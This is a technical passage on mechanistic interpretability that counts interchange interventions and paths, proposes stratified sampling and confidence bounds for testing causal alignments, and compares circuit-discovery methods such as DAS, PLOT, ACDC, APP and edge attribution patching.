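The paper gives numbers only for this example. The general formulas and the odds that follow come from elementary counting, not from a published source.

Suppose there are $N$ inputs and $k$ high-level variables. An intervention either leaves a variable alone or takes its value from one of $N$ sources, so each variable has $1+N$ options. With $N$ possible bases, the total is

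$$N(1+N)^k.$$

For the equality network this is $81 \times 82^2 = 544{,}644$, which matches the published counts of 81 ordinary runs, 13,122 single swaps and 531,441 two-source interventions. Each additional variable multiplies the total by $N+1$. The total would be about $10^{21}$ with ten variables and the same 81 inputs, and about $10^{12}$ with only two variables but 10,000 prompts.

The high-level model has far fewer cases, because its output doesn't depend on which source supplied a value. Each of its two variables is either left alone, set to True or set to False, which gives $3^2 = 9$ settings for each of 81 inputs, or 729 cases. When both variables are set, one high-level case corresponds to about 1,640 interventions on the network. Running only one of them would assume that activations that represent the same value are interchangeable, which is part of the claim under test.

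In the handcrafted network, most of the 544,644 interventions are repeats. The part for $Y_1$ has seven possible states, one for equal shapes and one for each of the six ordered pairs of unequal shapes (barring coincidences in the random encodings). The part for $Y_2$ also has seven, so the later layers process only $7 \times 7 = 49$ different states. A trained network rarely repeats its activations exactly, and its leftover activations vary with the base, so an experimenter can't count on repeats to reduce the number of interventions to run.

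### Nested interventions and paths

Nesting makes the numbers grow much faster. Let $I_m$ be the number of ways to set the variables at depth $m$, including the choice to leave them all alone. At depth 0,

$$I_0 = (1+N)^k.$$

One level up, each variable is either left alone or takes its value from a source run, and that run can have any of the $I_m$ interventions in place. So

$$I_{m+1} = (1+N\,I_m)^k.$$

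For the equality network, $I_0$ is 6,724, $I_1$ is $544{,}645^2$, or about $3 \times 10^{11}$, and $I_2$ is about $6 \times 10^{26}$. Counting the choice of base multiplies each by 81.

These are counts of descriptions, many of which have the same effect. Since nesting never changes the prediction in hierarchical equality, the $3 \times 10^{11}$ descriptions produce only nine settings of the high-level model. In the handcrafted network they produce 64 different interventions, because each part is either left alone or set to one of its seven states. More generally, if all $k$ variables are True or False, the high-level model has at most $3^k$ settings at any depth.

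Drawing nested interventions at random from all the descriptions therefore makes little sense. The experimenter can instead use the high-level model to pick those in which the first insertion changes the stored value.

Path-specific effects have a similar problem. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. On its way through a layer, a path can pass through one of the heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. This gives $13 \times 2 = 26$ options per layer and

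$$26^{12} \approx 10^{17}$$

paths from input to output. At a million paths per second, testing each one once would take about 3,000 years. The count ignores token positions, and including them would make it larger still.

### What random trials mostly test

With three shapes, the two shapes in a random pair are equal one time in three. A value from a random source therefore differs from the base's value with probability $2 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$. Random two-source interventions divide up as follows.

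| Inserted values that differ from the base's | Share of trials | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25/81 = 31% | Same as the base's ordinary answer |
| One | 40/81 = 49% | The opposite answer |
| Both | 16/81 = 20% | Same as the base's ordinary answer |

In about half of the trials, the predicted output is the answer that the network would have produced without the insertions. A network unaffected by both insertions would score 51%, and one that always produced the first source's ordinary answer would score 56%.

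Neither network can pass a trial in which the base and both sources give the same ordinary answer but the predicted output is the opposite. To find how often this happens, let $p$ be the probability that a pair is equal. The two sources have to differ in both variables, for instance with both pairs equal in one source and both unequal in the other. Only then do they agree on the ordinary answer while the mixture of their values gives the opposite one. The probability of this is $4p^2(1-p)^2$. The shared answer is True in half of these cases and False in the other half, so whatever the base's answer is, it matches half the time. The share of such trials is

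$$2p^2(1-p)^2,$$

which for $p = \tfrac13$ is 8/81, or about 10%.

These trials are the best at distinguishing a network that combines the two inserted values from one that passes on an answer from one of its runs. But an experimenter who ran only these trials would miss some other errors. In the two-bit toy task used earlier to compare single and joint swaps, 8 of the 64 two-source interventions are of this kind. The network that keeps its final answer in the part for $Y_1$ fails all eight. The network with the side route passes all eight, because it errs only when both values differ from the base's, and the predicted output then equals the base's answer. The network that errs when three different inputs mix also passes all eight, because the three runs in each trial have the same answer and only two inputs have any given answer.

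Drawing the objects independently can make the problem much worse. Chang and colleagues use a version of hierarchical equality with 100 objects. With independent draws, only 1% of pairs would be equal. About 98% of single swaps would then leave the variable's value unchanged, so swapping an irrelevant part of a network that solves the task would score about 98%. Only about one trial in 5,100 would have a predicted output that differs from all three ordinary answers.

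Chang and colleagues avoid this by testing each variable on two separate sets of input pairs, one where the pairs change the variable's value and one where they don't. They point out that earlier work mixed the two, and that a method that finds nothing can still get a high average if most pairs leave the value unchanged. Their tests set one variable from one source, but separating the sets is even more useful with several sources, because there are more ways for a trial to change nothing.

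### Rare failures

A large random sample can still miss an error confined to a few combinations. Take the earlier example of a network with ten independent binary variables that errs only when all ten inserted values differ from the base's. If every trial sets all ten variables from random sources, one in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ fails. The chance that 1,000 trials include no failure is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.38.$$

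The experimenter would need about 3,070 trials to bring this below 5%. But if she chose the sources so that all ten values differed from the base's, the first trial would fail.

The same formula tells her what a perfect score allows her to conclude. If the true failure rate is $f$, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives approximately

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

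After 1,000 trials without a failure, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This bound applies only to the kind of trial she sampled. In the ten-variable example, the failure rate of one in 1,024 is within the bound, but the network fails every time all ten values change.

The bound also requires that the trials be independent and that she didn't use them to fit the alignment. Suppose she draws 50 inputs and recombines them into 10,000 trials. The trials share inputs, so the relevant $n$ is closer to 50 than to 10,000. If the network mishandles a kind of input that makes up 1% of the data, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 inputs is of that kind, in which case no number of recombinations will reveal the failure.

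### Choosing a sample in groups

Since a random sample puts most of its trials where errors are least likely to show, it is better to divide the interventions into groups, or strata, and to sample each separately. The high-level model makes this cheap, because it can classify a proposed trial before the network runs at all. One workable scheme is this:

1. Set aside inputs that played no part in finding the alignment.
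2. Divide the trials by how many variables they set. For each number, choose the particular variables at random, or try every combination if there are few.
3. Within each group, divide the trials again by how many of the inserted values differ from the values the variables would otherwise have had in the base run.
4. Mark the trials whose predicted output differs from the ordinary answer for the base and for every source.
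5. Run the same number of trials in each group, and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and the number of trials for each.

If random draws almost never produce trials for some group, the experimenter can build them. For hierarchical equality with 100 objects, she would choose one source, then a second with the opposite value for both variables. Nested trials and combinations of high-level values that no input produces should each have their own groups.

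With ten variables, the second and third steps give 65 groups. Running 1,000 trials per group takes 65,000 trials, compared with the $10^{21}$ interventions that 81 inputs allow. The groups that set five of the ten variables are the hardest to cover, because there are 252 ways to choose the five. If the network always failed for just one of these choices, a group's 1,000 trials would miss the failure about 2% of the time.

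A single average hides differences between the groups. A network that fails every trial in which both equalities change, and passes all the others, would score 80% on random two-source interventions, or 67% if the three rows of the table were weighted equally. The definition of IIA allows either average, but readers need to know that the network scores 0% when both equalities change. An experimenter who wants to report one overall number should state the weights.

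She also has to allow for the number of groups. If ten groups each have no failures, she can't be 95% confident that all ten 95% bounds are correct. She can be if she uses $5.3/n$ instead of $3/n$ as the bound for each group.

Sampling in groups assumes that the researcher can guess which features of a trial matter. When she can't, a search for failures can complement it. The greedy search that Wang and colleagues ran on their GPT-2 small circuit exposed a large discrepancy that random knockouts had missed. But a search doesn't estimate how common failures are, so its result should be reported alongside the IIA scores rather than averaged into them.

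### The cost of running the trials

An intervention with $k$ sources takes $k+1$ forward passes through the network, one for each source and one for the base. The high-level model also has to run on the same inputs, but this usually takes negligible compute.

Storing the source activations saves most of this work, because the activations for $Y_1$ on a given input are the same in every trial that uses that input as an unmodified source. Running every two-source intervention in the equality network from scratch would take about 1.59 million passes. Running the 81 inputs once, storing their activations and then running one intervened pass per trial takes 531,522. The saving grows with the number of sources, since each trial needs one new pass however many variables it sets. If the experimenter also stores the base run, she can start each intervened pass at the first layer she changes.

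In a nested intervention, a researcher can store only the innermost runs ahead of time. Suppose a depth-1 intervention sets two variables, and the source run for each of them also has two variables set. This takes seven passes: four ordinary source runs, two intervened source runs and the base run. If she has already stored the ordinary runs, only three passes remain. At depth 2, the same branching takes 15 passes, or seven if the ordinary runs are stored. Intervened source runs are also worth keeping, because she can insert their activations into many different bases.

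Reusing stored runs reduces the compute each trial needs, but it makes the trials dependent, which invalidates the $3/n$ bound. Fresh inputs are better for small networks, where a forward pass takes very little compute. For large networks, a reasonable compromise is to store a large pool of runs and use each one in only a few trials per group.

### The cost of finding an alignment

All of this assumes that the experimenter already knows which parts of the network to set. Finding those parts is a separate step that often takes more computation than the interventions themselves. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, learns a rotation for each candidate location, so the experimenter has to repeat the training for every layer and every number of directions under consideration.

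Chang and colleagues' method, PLOT, narrows the search without training any rotations. Over a set of input pairs, it records how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level answer, and how swapping each candidate part of the network changes the output probabilities. It then pairs variables with parts whose swaps have similar effects, using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Finally, it tries the best matches at different strengths on a second set of pairs and keeps the one with the highest IIA.

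On the hierarchical equality task, the candidates were the 48 hidden neurons of a small network. PLOT took 3.94 seconds on average and reached an IIA of 0.993. A full DAS search, which had to train 96 rotations (one for each combination of two variables, three layers and 16 possible numbers of directions), took 184.31 seconds and reached 0.997.

For harder tasks, Chang and colleagues use PLOT to choose the location and then train DAS only there. They compare this with DAS at every location:

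| Task | Guided DAS, time | Full DAS, time | Guided DAS, IIA | Full DAS, IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two 4-bit numbers, small recurrent network | 15.2 s | 54.7 s | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2-2B | 25.3 min | 509.6 min | 0.875 | 0.896 |

Gemma-2-2B is a language model with 26 layers, so skipping most of them can save more time. The times include testing the selected alignments but not training the networks.

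These alignments are not ready for multi-source tests. Chang and colleagues fit and score each variable separately, so the part of the network aligned with one variable may overlap with the part aligned with another. In one of their equality runs, DAS selected ten directions for the first equality and four for the second, in the same layer of 16 neurons, using independently learned rotations. Before setting the two variables from different sources, an experimenter would have to check that the two groups of directions are perpendicular, or fit them together in one rotation.

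The addition network would suit nested tests because its high-level model carries a digit from each position to the next, so the carries form a chain. PLOT located the first three carries at successive steps of the network's computation. With 256 possible inputs and three variables, there are about 4.3 billion interventions even without nesting. Running them all would take a lot of compute, but it is easy to sample them in groups.

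### Testing connections one at a time

A researcher who doesn't yet have a high-level model searches instead for the components and connections that matter for a behaviour, before proposing what they compute. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023).

ACDC starts from the complete graph of the network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it tests the incoming connections one by one. It replaces the value a connection carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, one that lacks the feature under study, and measures how far the network's output distribution moves from the original. If the replacement increases that difference by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Otherwise, it keeps the connection. ACDC runs the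 corrupted prompts only once, without interventions, and stores their activations for reuse.

ACDC tests each connection at most once. It doesn't have to test all $10^{17}$ paths separately, because different paths share connections. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections when a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. On a task where the model must name a year later than a given one, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier manual work had also found.

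ACDC is greedy, so the order in which it tests connections matters. If two connections are redundant, it removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the resulting circuit includes only one of the network's two routes. Conmy and colleagues report that the order of the connections affected the result in one of their experiments.

They also found that ACDC fails with some settings. On two small transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. Small losses can also add up, because ACDC makes thousands of removals and each may add a loss almost as large as the threshold.

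Every trial in such a search mixes only a prompt and its corrupted counterpart. A circuit that passes has therefore not been tested with any intervention that combines three inputs, so the search can't replace multi-source tests of any algorithm the researcher later proposes.

### Removing candidates before the search

*APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for path patching by first discarding attention heads that appear irrelevant. It uses a method from model compression that scores heads from their weights and activations, which takes little computation. One version uses the activations on ordinary prompts, and the other uses the difference in activations between a prompt and its corrupted counterpart. A head stays in the search if either version keeps it.

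Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and five tasks, this removed 56% of the heads on average. Path patching on the remaining heads took 60% to 93% less time and required 2.45 to 14.87 times fewer arithmetic operations. A reduction larger than 56% makes sense because path patching tests pairs of heads, and keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs.

The faster search finds slightly worse circuits. Its circuits preserved 70% of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76% for the full search. For the task with the two names in GPT-2 small, it recovered 18 of the 21 heads that full path patching found, but only about a third on a pronoun task in GPT-2 large. The search never causally tests the heads that its first stage discards, and that stage scores heads without considering how they interact. Andersen and colleagues also leave out the MLPs, which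 some tasks depend on heavily.

### Gradient estimates and the interactions they omit

Gradients offer a much bigger saving. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching a connection instead of measuring it. For a connection $e$ and a measure of performance $M$, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e}\,\big(h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}}\big),$$

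where $h_e$ is the activation that the connection carries. In words, it multiplies the difference between the two runs by how sensitive the output is to small changes at that point. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so three passes are enough to score every connection in the network for a pair of prompts. ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each connection.

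The estimate treats the network as linear around its ordinary run, so it can miss nonlinear effects and interactions, as Barez and colleagues note. For two activations $a$ and $b$, it adds the effects estimated from their separate slopes and has no term for what happens when both change together. In the earlier network that multiplies two factors, the gradient correctly gives the separate effects as 6 and 8, which sum to 14, but patching both changes the output by 26.

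Redundant connections are harder to rank by gradient. Suppose two connections carry values $a$ and $b$, both 1 in the ordinary run and 0 in the corrupted one, and the output is $\min(1, a+b)$. A small change to either value doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are zero, even though removing both connections takes the output from 1 to 0. ACDC would keep one of the two, whereas a ranking by gradient would drop both.

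Gradients can even miss the effect of a single swap. A smooth version of the equality rule for two bits is

$$1-(a-b)^2,$$

which is 1 when the bits are equal and 0 when they are not. At $a = b = 1$ both slopes are zero, so the estimated effect of changing either bit is zero, but actually changing one takes the output from 1 to 0. Barez and colleagues list several refinements that improve the estimates, including EAP-IG and EAP-GP. They also describe methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections a network can lose, all at the same time. These usually find smaller circuits, but their results depend on random starting points and training settings.

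Estimates like these are still a sensible way to decide what to test first. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form only 10,296 pairs, so a researcher can patch every pair directly. The 32,000 connections form about 512 million pairs, so she will have to rank them. But a ranking from the intact network may discard components whose effects appear only in combination, such as the dormant backup that Gong and colleagues proved no such score can identify. She should therefore run real joint interventions on a random sample of the low-ranked pairs as well as on the highest-ranked ones. If she samples 1,000 low-ranked pairs and none shows an interaction, the $3/n$ bound implies that at most about 0.3% of the pairs she set aside are likely to have an interaction that her prompts could reveal.
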